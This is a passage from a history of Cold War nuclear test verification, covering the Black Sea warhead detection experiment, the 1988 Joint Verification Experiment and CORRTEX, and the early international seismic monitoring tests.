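The helicopter system, tested as a way to monitor an arms agreement, was already in use for spying. Belyaev and colleagues list American ships that it had inspected in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, including the aircraft carrier *America*, and report that it detected nuclear weapons on some of them. Some months after the experiment, staff at the Kurchatov Institute told Cochran that the system could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one.

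### What the gamma rays revealed

The American detector registered 393 counts a second on the loaded launcher, 36 on the empty one next to it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated that a rise in the same detector's count could have revealed the warhead from 2 to 5 metres away, because the background varied by about a factor of two over 30 metres of ship. With a uniform background, the range would have been 13 to 20 metres. Looking for the gamma-ray lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 was more reliable and would have worked from about 4 metres above the launcher.

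The Americans had expected the warhead's gamma-ray spectrum to show a strong signal from uranium-238 and none from uranium-235, because they assumed that a layer of uranium-238 would shield the rest. They found the reverse. Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, concluded that all the uranium in the warhead was highly enriched and that almost no heavy metal lay between it and the detector. The spectrum also had a strong line at 2,614 keV, from a decay product of uranium-232. Uranium-232 forms in reactors, so Soviet factories must have recycled reactor uranium into weapons. The gamma rays at this energy penetrate well, which would make such warheads easier to find.

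How much the spectrum revealed about the warhead's design depended on who analysed it. Fetter, Cochran and their co-authors tried to reconstruct the warhead and found that many designs fitted the data, with anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium and 3 to 10 centimetres of high explosive. They concluded that a detector could not reveal sensitive details if inspectors used it in only a few places for less than an hour. The Russian weapon laboratories disputed this. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later started from a library of American designs and searched for the parameters that best fitted the spectrum. Cochran heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon fuelled largely by highly enriched uranium. He thought the finding interesting but harmless to Soviet security. Still, it was more than the academic physicists had extracted, which makes Khariton's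 objections look more reasonable. As in Field Test 34, only people with detailed knowledge of weapons could judge how much a measurement disclosed.

The Soviet hosts' main safeguard was a time limit, which the American inspectors broke. The evening before the experiment, Soviet officials told Cochran that his team could record for only 10 minutes. A KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce the limit. Cochran and Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, added "setup and calibration" periods before the official count and came away with about 24 minutes of data.

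### What shielding would have changed

The trial could not measure how often inspectors would miss a concealed weapon, because nobody tried to hide the warhead, the experimenters knew which launcher held it, and they had no decoys to test. The experimenters could only calculate what hiding a warhead would require.

The Soviet Navy would have needed to weaken the 2,614 keV gamma-ray line a hundredfold to hide it from a detector outside the launcher. A layer of tungsten could have done this, and it would have fit in the 12-centimetre gap around the missile. Inspectors could have found the tungsten by looking inside or by checking whether gamma rays from their own source passed through. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* estimates that hiding a plutonium weapon from a hand-held neutron detector, held one metre away for a minute, would instead take a lithium hydride blanket 20 centimetres thick, weighing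 at least 300 kilograms. Stopping the gamma rays from a depleted-uranium layer would take 600 to 1,200 kilograms of tungsten. This much shielding is impractical for most deployed weapons, but a crew could put a warhead in a shielded box or room during an inspection.

A host could also leave its warheads ashore until a crisis. The American and Soviet scientists met in Washington that December and agreed that the detectors could identify this type of missile as the Soviet Navy normally deployed it. They also agreed that warheads would be extremely difficult to find if they were shielded or stored near a reactor.

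### Washington's objections

The United States government had opposed the experiment. *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (Cochran 1989) describes a State Department briefing in June 1989 at which officials explained why. The US Navy feared that a visit to a Soviet warship would set a precedent for Soviet inspections of American ships, which would undermine its policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. The Navy kept that policy partly because many foreign ports were sensitive about nuclear weapons. Inspections might also reveal the design of American warheads. Navy representatives and others added that the exercise would prove nothing, since a navy could shield its warheads, move them below deck or keep them on shore.

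On secrecy, Cochran replied that the measurements had revealed nothing of military significance and that engineers could build an instrument to report only whether certain lines were present. The Livermore analysis later suggested that the first claim was too confident, but the second did not depend on it. On concealment, he conceded that shielding or storage ashore could defeat the detectors, but argued that no verification tool was foolproof on its own. He proposed checking missiles on land, sealing their canisters and launchers, and using detectors on ships as added insurance. George Lewis, a Stanford researcher who was aboard the *Slava*, thought that on any surface warship equipped to launch cruise missiles, crews would have to cut through the deck to move an assembled missile below. Another researcher, John Townsend, reached a similar view after touring several classes of American ship.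 The Los Angeles Times' *Difficulty of Warhead Detection Is Disputed* quotes him as saying, "It's as if our ships were designed to make verification easy."

These arguments answer the claim that inspection at sea was hopeless, but they are weaker against the Navy's worry about precedent, because no detector could confirm that a missile was conventional without breaking the Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. Cochran suggested taking all nuclear weapons off surface ships for a trial period of two to five years, so that there would be nothing to confirm or deny. He proposed a version of this to Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Powell replied in December 1989 that storing the weapons ashore did not fit the way the Navy operated, that reloading them in a crisis could send an exaggerated signal, and that nobody had yet found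 an effective way to verify such an arrangement.

Scientists who stage a private demonstration want it to succeed, so they may accept conditions that favour the method, such as an unshielded warhead in an exposed launcher. They also cannot commit their government to anything. But they can try ideas that officials avoid for fear of weakening their bargaining position. Cochran is open about the political purpose of the Black Sea experiment. He considers its physics the less significant result, and argues that policymakers who ignore a thoughtful report will pay attention when scientists go into the field and invite the press. To their credit, the organisers published the failures on the *Slava* along with the successes.

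### Test-ban talks and cruise missiles

The seismic project had visible political effects within weeks. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who worked on the measure, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even test-ban advocates had given it no chance. He credits both the Soviet moratorium and the NRDC's agreement, whose effects are hard to separate. The Senate agreed to a halt six years later.

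The project's effect on official talks is harder to establish. From 1982 to 1990, American and Soviet negotiators reworked the verification rules for two unratified treaties on underground explosions. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw in seismic methods. The project's stations supplied data on one of those uncertainties, how seismic waves travel out of the Soviet test site. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* (a Russian retrospective on the "Soviet-American project"), go further and credit the demonstration with getting stalled negotiations moving. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, likewise argues that an international community of disarmament advocates considerably influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing. Much of this testimony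 comes from participants. Still, Soviet authorities had clearly accepted American instruments near their test site two years before the governments jointly measured nuclear explosions there and in Nevada.

The Black Sea experiment had no comparable effect on START. In September 1989, two months after the scientists left Yalta, American and Soviet officials agreed to set the cruise missile issue aside and continue the rest of the talks. The treaty did not limit the missiles. Instead, each government promised to declare how many nuclear-armed cruise missiles it planned to deploy, with no inspections to check the figures.

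Several differences help to explain this. A seismic station could sit some 200 kilometres from a test site and reveal little except explosions and earthquakes, whereas a radiation detector had to come within metres of a warhead aboard a warship. Both countries also hosted seismic stations, but the US Navy never offered a ship. The Navy was ahead in deploying these missiles and, as Fetter and von Hippel observe, the American government felt no urgency about limiting them. The detectors could also show only whether a missile in a known launcher was nuclear-armed, not how many small missiles a country had built and stored elsewhere.

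In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush pledged to remove tactical nuclear weapons, including nuclear-armed cruise missiles, from American surface ships. Gorbachev made a similar pledge about a week later. Both sides carried out their pledges over the next two years or so, without a treaty or any joint verification.

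## The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, two years after privately run seismic stations began recording in Kazakhstan, the American and Soviet governments each exploded a nuclear device at their own test site while scientists from the other country measured its yield. The Joint Verification Experiment was meant to settle how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests, which both countries had signed but neither had ratified.

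### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that both governments wanted an agreement partly to strengthen détente, and that their delegations drafted the text with the limit left blank. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Richard Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, so van der Vink and Paine think the Americans probably chose 150 because it would interfere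 least with their weapons programme.

The limit took effect only in 1976, and the United States used the interval to test new warheads at two to seven times the threshold. That year the two countries also signed a companion treaty applying the same limit to individual "peaceful" explosions, such as those used for excavation. Jimmy Carter then withdrew both treaties from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban. Ronald Reagan opposed a complete ban and argued that the United States could not verify even the existing limit. Both governments promised to observe the limit anyway, and Americans spent the next decade arguing about whether the Soviet Union was doing so.

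### How geology inflated Soviet yields

Seismologists estimate yield from the size of the seismic waves that an explosion produces. They average the readings from many stations into a magnitude $m$, and then use a formula fitted to explosions of known yield:

$$m = a + b\log_{10} Y,$$

where $Y$ is the yield in kilotons and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield.

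The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Nevada's rock is unusually hot at depth and therefore absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock around Semipalatinsk, as the private stations' recordings also indicated. An explosion of the same size therefore registers about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress.

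The government kept its values of $a$ and $b$ secret, but an example with a plausible slope of $b = 0.75$ and a difference of 0.35 units gives an idea of the effect. If analysts apply the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without a correction, they will overestimate the yield by a factor of

$$10^{0.35/0.75} \approx 2.9.$$

A test of exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440, and any test above 51 kilotons would appear to break the treaty. American officials had good reason to know this, because in 1965 the United States had exploded an 80-kiloton device, Longshot, on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula had put its yield at 300.

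In April 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests nevertheless began reporting Soviet yields well above the limit. Carter's officials protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test, even though this made false accusations more likely. In the example above, a 150-kiloton test would still look like one of about 260 kilotons with half the correction.

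The government later increased the correction several times but kept telling Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, Reagan's advisory committee on arms control called the evidence "ambiguous" in the same sentence that found a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence weaker still. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, which was within the scatter expected if none had exceeded the limit. The same methods put a similar number of American tests above the limit. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, who had no obvious interest in excusing Moscow, also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

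### What a factor of two means

Even with the right correction, yield estimates still vary randomly. American officials described their seismic methods as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American negotiators, told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300 kilotons. He argued that tests at 300 to 450 kilotons would have real military value because most Soviet long-range missile warheads were then in the 500-kiloton range.

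But a government planning to cheat could not rely on measurement error to hide a violation. A 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 of looking legal, and two such tests would have one chance in 1,600 of both looking legal. Smaller violations were harder to catch. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would look legal about one time in five, and improving the accuracy from a factor of two to a factor of 1.3 would cut that to about one in 60. Better measurement would have been useful if a 200-kiloton test mattered militarily. The Nixon and Ford administrations had thought that it did not, at least compared with what the limit denied the Soviet Union. However accurate the instruments, an honest government that tested right at the limit would still face suspicion, because about half the estimates would come out above it.

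The treaty would have partly solved this problem by requiring each country, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct part of its test sites. Seismologists could then have used those yields to fit a local formula. But the Senate would not approve the treaty without better verification, so the two countries never exchanged the data that would have improved it. Many experts also doubted yields that the other side supplied and nobody could check, so somebody would have to measure at least one Soviet explosion at the test site.

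### Measuring a shock wave with a cable

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for an on-site method called CORRTEX, short for "continuous reflectometry for radius versus time experiments". It uses the fact that a bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the surrounding rock. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, explains how it works:

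1. Crews drill a shaft for the nuclear device, typically about 650 metres deep for a test near the limit. They drill a slightly deeper "satellite" hole alongside, no more than about 10 metres from where the device will sit.
2. They lower an electrical cable into the satellite hole and fill both holes.
3. A recorder on the surface sends pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse bounces back from the end of the cable, and its travel time gives the distance to that point to within about 5 centimetres.
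4. When the device explodes, its electromagnetic pulse reaches the recorder and marks the starting time. The shock wave then crushes the cable from the bottom up, so each pulse comes back sooner than the last.
5. Analysts convert the length of the remaining cable, $L(t)$, into the radius of the shock wave. If the cable hangs straight at a distance $d$ from the device, and the wave first crushes it at length $L_0$, then $R(t) = \sqrt{d^2 + (L_0 - L(t))^2}$.
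6. They find the yield that best fits the measured radii.

For the last step, American analysts used a formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with $R$ in metres, $t$ in milliseconds and $Y$ in kilotons:

$$R(t) = 6.29\,Y^{1/3}\left(\frac{t}{Y^{1/3}}\right)^{0.475}.$$

The formula puts the shock wave 15.1 metres from the centre one millisecond after a 150-kiloton explosion, and 14.1 metres from it after a 100-kiloton explosion. A test at the limit and one a third below it therefore differ by only a metre, so crews have to survey both holes very carefully.

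The formula is a fit to past American tests and works only for a short time after detonation. At 150 kilotons, analysts use data from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds, while the shock wave's radius grows from 11 to 24 metres. During that interval the radius depends very little on the type of rock, at least at American test sites. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton explosion in granite, data from the right interval gave an estimate close to the true yield, while data from a wider interval gave estimates from about 45 to 175 kilotons. For one small explosion in loose sediment, the formula gave only about 60 per cent of the true yield.

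The container holding the device can also distort the result. A long container produces a shock wave that is initially more like a cylinder than a sphere, so the cable may register only part of the yield. The inspecting party therefore needs samples of the surrounding rock and limits on the container's size. Its staff may also have to spend about ten weeks at the host's test site for each explosion.

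### CORRTEX and seismic estimates compared

The table gives the accuracy that American government officials and outside scientists expected before the experiment. Each range should contain 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range for a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as the US government described its own practice | 2 | 75–300 |
| Best seismic methods, from outside the Soviet Union, site not calibrated | 1.5–1.6 | roughly 95–240 |
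| Best seismic methods, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX at the Soviet site | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX in Nevada | 1.15 | 130–173 |

Seismologists expected to reduce the uncertainty below a factor of two by combining estimates from several kinds of seismic wave. Combining $n$ independent methods that each have an uncertainty factor of $K$ gives a factor of $K^{1/\sqrt{n}}$, so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. In Nevada, researchers at the Pentagon's research agency combined three measures with factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 and got 1.33. Averaging cannot remove an error that affects every estimate in the same way, such as one caused by the difference in geology, but calibrating the test site with an explosion of known yield can.

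On these figures, CORRTEX had no advantage at a calibrated Soviet site. Van der Vink and Paine report that the State Department based its forecast for CORRTEX there on only four trials with a satellite hole, all in Nevada. Americans had used CORRTEX in about 100 of their own tests, but nearly always with the cable in the same shaft as the device. Lamb points out that CORRTEX, which officials called "direct", infers yield from ground motion, as seismic methods do, and that both can have systematic errors.

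These critics were not independent of one another. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Lamb did some of its analysis, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which favoured a test ban. But when administration witnesses attacked the study before Congress in June 1988, they produced no technical evidence against it, even after the committee asked for some.

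### Preparing the experiment

In April 1987 Soviet officials proposed experiments at both test sites to compare methods and move the talks along. That September the two foreign ministers agreed to resume formal negotiations in stages, starting with verification of the two unratified treaties and eventually leading to an end to testing. Washington wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX at Semipalatinsk, and Moscow wanted to demonstrate seismic monitoring in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Tests to Aid in Verification*. Soviet officials had objected that the CORRTEX cable would be so close to the device that Americans might use it to spy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, they had dropped this objection by the December summit, and the two governments agreed to try both methods on explosions of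 100 to 150 kilotons.

In January 1988 each side sent 20 testing experts to the other's site to see how the hosts worked. Drilling began in March. In Moscow at the end of May, the foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement, which ran to 105 single-spaced pages with its annex. Lamb reports that the agreement allowed each side to put cables in both the device's shaft and the satellite hole at both sites, and to use recordings from five of its own distant seismic stations. On 28 June each government also gave the other the yields, recordings and geological data for five of its past large tests. Government seismologists thus received the kind of calibration data that the 1974 treaty had promised, although it was still unratified.

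The experimenters had no known yield to judge the methods against. Soviet officials had suggested that each country supply the device for the other's site, so that the inspecting party could calculate the yield from its own design. The governments decided instead that each would explode its own device at home, and agreed to treat the result from the cable in the device's shaft as the true yield. This practical compromise favoured the American method, because a seismic estimate that differed from the cable's would count as wrong. The cable in the satellite hole relied on the same physics as the one in the shaft, so agreement between them could not rule out an error in both.

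### Protecting the host's secrets

The host had three main worries. Foreign staff would watch weeks of test preparations and would have to examine the outside of the container to check that it would not distort the shock wave. Their cables could also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which contains sensitive information about the device's design and performance.

American engineers had designed the CORRTEX recorder to avoid capturing the sensitive part of that pulse. Lamb suggested that the United States could require the same of Soviet equipment in Nevada and insist on metal enclosures to shield the recorders from stray signals. These measures resemble the information barriers that engineers later developed for warheads. A satellite hole also keeps the inspecting party's cable away from the device, although in this experiment both sides had also agreed to cables in the device's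 shaft.

The American weapons laboratories concluded that they could manage Soviet visits without harming security or their test programme. They worried more about visits to tests of directed-energy weapons, whose larger and more complicated containers might reveal more from the outside. The hosts could avoid that problem in 1988 by choosing a simpler device.

### Kearsarge and Semipalatinsk

The United States exploded its device, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August. The Soviet Union followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

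| | Kearsarge, Nevada | Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Device and site | American | Soviet |
| Inspecting party's cables | Soviet sensors in both holes | American CORRTEX cables in both holes |
| Nearby seismic stations | Soviet scientists used the privately run stations | US government chose not to record |
| Distant seismic stations | Both countries' networks | Both countries' networks |
| Yield reported in public | CORRTEX: 155 and 163 kilotons; seismic: about 140 | Withheld by the US government |

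Soviet scientists had their own techniques for following a shock wave. One technique reportedly used a string of switches that the wave destroyed one after another, instead of timing pulses in a cable.

The Kearsarge test embarrassed the Americans, who had expected a yield of about 140 kilotons. Their seismic network reportedly confirmed that figure, but newspapers reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 and 163. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'" and reported that Soviet seismic stations had also measured 140 kilotons. The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, replied that the yield was "clearly below" the limit and that neither side had a problem with it.

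If the yield was 140 kilotons, the higher reading was 16 per cent too high. That was within the 30 per cent error forecast for CORRTEX at Soviet sites but just outside the 15 per cent claimed for Nevada. Lamb calculated that, if the Nevada claim was right, two readings this high would occur only about once in 300 tries. The Energy Department reportedly decided to settle the matter by radiochemistry, which estimates yield from the products of the nuclear reactions. The method that American officials had dismissed as inadequate had come closer to the expected yield, although one explosion could not establish which method was better.

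For the second explosion, a huge American C-5 transport aircraft flew in to the Semipalatinsk test site, and one local reportedly asked, "Is this war?", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. On the day of the explosion, before the two sides could have compared their results, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

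Outside scientists could not check the claim either, because the US government would not release the Soviet data. Thomas Cochran, who had helped set up the private stations, testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow proposed publishing the data and the Americans refused. A former American negotiator said the two sides had never agreed to release it. A lawsuit to obtain the data failed.

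In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions at Semipalatinsk. A seismic station in Norway had recorded usable waves from four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from those recordings all agreed with the published figures to within a factor of 1.3. This supported the claim that seismic methods could match CORRTEX, though the sample was small and the comparison depended on the Soviet figures being accurate.

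Neither part of the experiment tested how well CORRTEX would work if the host tried to deceive the visitors. Both hosts wanted a successful measurement and helped the visitors get one. Lamb warned that engineers had not thoroughly explored which arrangements of device and container would give misleading readings, or how a host might exploit them.

### Was CORRTEX a way to delay a test ban?

Critics argued that the administration had chosen CORRTEX because it was useless for verifying a complete ban. The inspecting party has to know about a test in advance and spend weeks preparing for it, so the method cannot detect secret tests. It was also impractical for verifying low yield limits, because measuring explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons would require crews to drill a hole that stayed within 2 to 5 metres of the device's shaft all the way down, which was at or beyond what drillers could do. If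 CORRTEX became the accepted standard, any treaty that could not use it might look unverifiable.

The best evidence for this came from Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post in nuclear arms control. He wrote in September 1988 that some officials regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues", because time spent on monitoring methods irrelevant to a complete ban made it easier to resist one. The administration had also turned down a congressional proposal in 1987 to install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

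The administration replied that testing had to continue as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons, and that ratifying the existing treaties was a practical first step. In a statement of 17 August, it described CORRTEX as the most accurate technique available (Reagan Library, 1988). Barker said that if Moscow accepted the method, the treaties could go to the Senate within six months. Lamb doubted the need for so much precision, but thought regular use of CORRTEX would establish a right to on-site inspection at test sites, make both testing programmes more open and add to the deterrent against cheating.

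Gaffney's account is hard to dismiss, but it does not prove that delay was the only motive, and the administration openly opposed a complete ban. The criticism also applies more strongly to routine use of CORRTEX than to the experiment. Seismologists needed one or two explosions of independently measured yield at Semipalatinsk to calibrate their formula, and the experiment could supply one. After that, sending dozens of people to every large test would have added little accuracy.

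The Office of Technology Assessment outlined a different series of steps for a government that wanted to restrict testing further. The two countries could begin with a limit of 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor well, while building a network designed to monitor limits as low as 1 or 2 kilotons. They would lower the limit as they learned how the network performed. CORRTEX would help only at the start, with calibration.

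Moscow's reasons for going along are less clear. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that negotiators had not wanted to offend Washington while they sought agreements on strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapon scientists, who faced growing pressure at home to stop testing, welcomed a diversion as much as their American counterparts did.

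### The 1990 protocol

The negotiators wrote both methods into a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the protocol provided for seismic monitoring and hydrodynamic measurement, the family of methods that includes CORRTEX, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It also counted explosions set off within a tenth of a second inside a circle two kilometres across as one test, according to the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, so a host could not evade the limit by splitting a large explosion into several smaller ones.

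American accusations softened in the meantime. In February 1990 the Bush administration's report on Soviet compliance dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 on 25 September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. The experiment helped by giving both governments a tested procedure and better data, but relations between them had also improved greatly since 1988.

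American inspectors never used CORRTEX to judge Soviet compliance under the ratified treaty, because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing. In February 1989 two tests at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive material, which led to a popular movement to close the site. The last test there took place that October. The Soviet Union carried out its final test on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

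Soviet and later Russian inspectors had more opportunity. The United States carried out over a dozen tests in Nevada between the last Soviet test and the moratorium Congress imposed in September 1992. Only tests held after the treaty took effect, with planned yields above 50 kilotons, would have qualified for routine measurement. Van der Vink and Paine do not record how many the visitors measured, but the total must have been small. Governments had argued over the method for most of a decade, and it was in routine use for less than two years, only at American tests.

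### Personal contact

Some participants thought the technique had mattered less than meeting one another. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, said the main result was the chance for "interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes both Mikhailov and Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapon laboratory, who took a similar view. Avrorin remembered an American at Semipalatinsk who said he had imagined Soviet people quite differently and could no longer see how the two countries could start a war.

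The contacts made during the experiment lasted, although participants who enjoyed the trip may well exaggerate its importance. American and Russian weapon scientists worked together for more than 20 years afterwards, on civilian as well as defence projects, and Soviet veterans of the experiment later wrote that thousands of people had taken part. Both governments sent delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary in 2013, but neither marked the 30th, although the scientists still exchanged letters.

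## From trial seismic networks to the global test-ban monitoring system

The Joint Verification Experiment measured two explosions that both governments had announced. To verify a complete test ban, monitors must first find any unannounced explosion among the earthquakes and quarry blasts that seismometers record every day. Scientists from dozens of countries practiced this over 20 years, and their last trial network became a permanent global system.

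### The 1958 design and Project Vela

Scientists from East and West first tried to design such a network in July 1958, at a Conference of Experts in Geneva. They had little data, and their main example was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test of September 1957 and the first underground nuclear explosion to leak no radioactive material. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, the US Atomic Energy Commission at first announced that seismometers had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. After an outcry from other scientists, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on an Alaskan recording that contained many other signals of similar size.

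British delegates proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismometers. The experts expected this network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which Soviet scientists estimated at 20 a year and American scientists at 100. This disagreement was an early form of the 1963 dispute over inspection numbers. Nobody built the posts. Judging by later networks, Console thinks they would have covered the whole world down to about magnitude 3, whereas magnitude 4 would have been a more usual standard. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in ground motion, so the experts had probably been too pessimistic about the network.

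The United States began Project Vela in 1959 to do the research that the conference had lacked. Its underground branch, Vela Uniform, supplied identical seismometers to about 120 observatories around the world, which made their readings comparable for the first time. It also set off nuclear explosions for seismologists to study. One was Longshot, the Alaskan explosion whose yield the Nevada formula later overestimated. Vela's scientists used two others to find out whether a cavity could hide a test. In 1964 a 5.3-kiloton explosion hollowed out a chamber in a Mississippi salt dome, and in 1966 they set off 0.38 kilotons inside it. The chamber weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. The reduction was smaller than theorists had calculated, but it showed that the method worked, at least for a small explosion in salt.

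### A standing group of experts

Diplomats in Geneva occasionally consulted seismologists, as they did in July 1973. According to Console, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left that meeting convinced that occasional visits would achieve little and wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the main multilateral forum for arms control talks, created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from both Cold War alliances and from neutral countries, and they adopted their reports by consensus. Their task was to specify a monitoring system and did not include deciding whether a ban was desirable.

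The group's first report, in 1978, proposed more than 50 stations and several international data centres, linked by the network that weather services used to exchange forecasts. That network was slow, with some lines carrying about 80 bits a second, so the group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, amplitude and period. Level II was mainly the waveform, the full record of how the ground moved, which a station would send only on request.

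American and Soviet interest in a complete ban soon faded, but the seismologists continued to meet. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits them with keeping the idea of a ban alive when governments had little or no interest in one. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concluded that scientists can do the preparatory work before political negotiations start. This was easier because a government could share earthquake data without revealing much about its weapons or committing itself to a treaty.

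The Group of Scientific Experts ran full-scale tests in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. It described them to the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the forum that had created the group, in its *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Thirty-Second Session* (1991) and *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996).

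| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 27 October–14 December 1984 | 22 April–9 June 1991 | 1 January 1995–February 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by August 1996 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by August 1996 |
| Data sent | Measurements only | Measurements and waveform segments | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, segments on request from auxiliary ones |
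| Data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Event reports | 953 events, about 19 a day | 40 per cent of events reported by all four centres | 99,212 events, about 53 a day |

### 1984: measurements by telex

In the first test, analysts at most stations read the seismograms by eye and filled in worksheets. National offices turned these into coded messages and sent them to experimental data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Each centre then had to work out which signals came from the same event. If a wave reaches station $i$ at time $t_i$, then

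$$t_i = t_0 + T(\Delta_i, h),$$

where $t_0$ is the time of the event, $h$ is its depth, $\Delta_i$ is its distance from the station and $T$ is the travel time given in standard tables. The event's latitude, longitude, depth and time are all unknown, so a centre normally needs arrivals at four or more stations. An array, a group of seismometers that can measure the direction of a wave, may make up for a missing station.

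Arrivals from unrelated events can also fit this equation by chance. Stockholm and Washington used a program designed to find as many events as possible, and their analysts then rejected 17 and 19 per cent of its preliminary results. In Moscow an analyst grouped the arrivals first, and the program was reliable only with more than eight to ten stations. Moscow rejected just 1 per cent of its preliminary events, but its final bulletins listed only 415, compared with 761 in Stockholm's and 757 in Washington's. Each of the other centres confirmed 87 per cent of Moscow's events, while Moscow confirmed fewer than half of theirs. The combined total of 953 events therefore includes many small ones that a stricter centre would have left out, and some may not have been real.

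Even Stockholm and Washington agreed on only about 80 per cent of their events, partly because they had received different data. About a quarter of the data the stations sent never reached any centre. At least one centre was reached by 89 per cent of the data from northern-hemisphere stations, but by only 44 per cent of the data from southern ones. The group dropped a planned fourth centre in Lima, partly because the lines to Peru could not carry the traffic. About 30 per cent of incoming messages were duplicates, and one message arrived 24 times. Nearly half of incoming messages had irregularities that staff had to correct by hand.

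The centres had time to compare their draft bulletins only in the last two weeks. Agreement then improved, and the Moscow centre confirmed about two thirds of the other centres' events. The group recommended digital instruments, at least six weeks of preparation instead of two, and better links between the centres.

The test showed much less about whether seismologists could tell an explosion from an earthquake. Depth is one of the best clues, because many earthquakes occur far deeper than anyone can drill. But for as many as 75 per cent of events, the uncertainty in the depth was larger than the estimated depth. Another clue is that an earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude, which seismologists measure from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Stockholm could compare the two kinds of wave for no more than a fifth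 of events above magnitude 4.5.

### 1991: sending part of the recording

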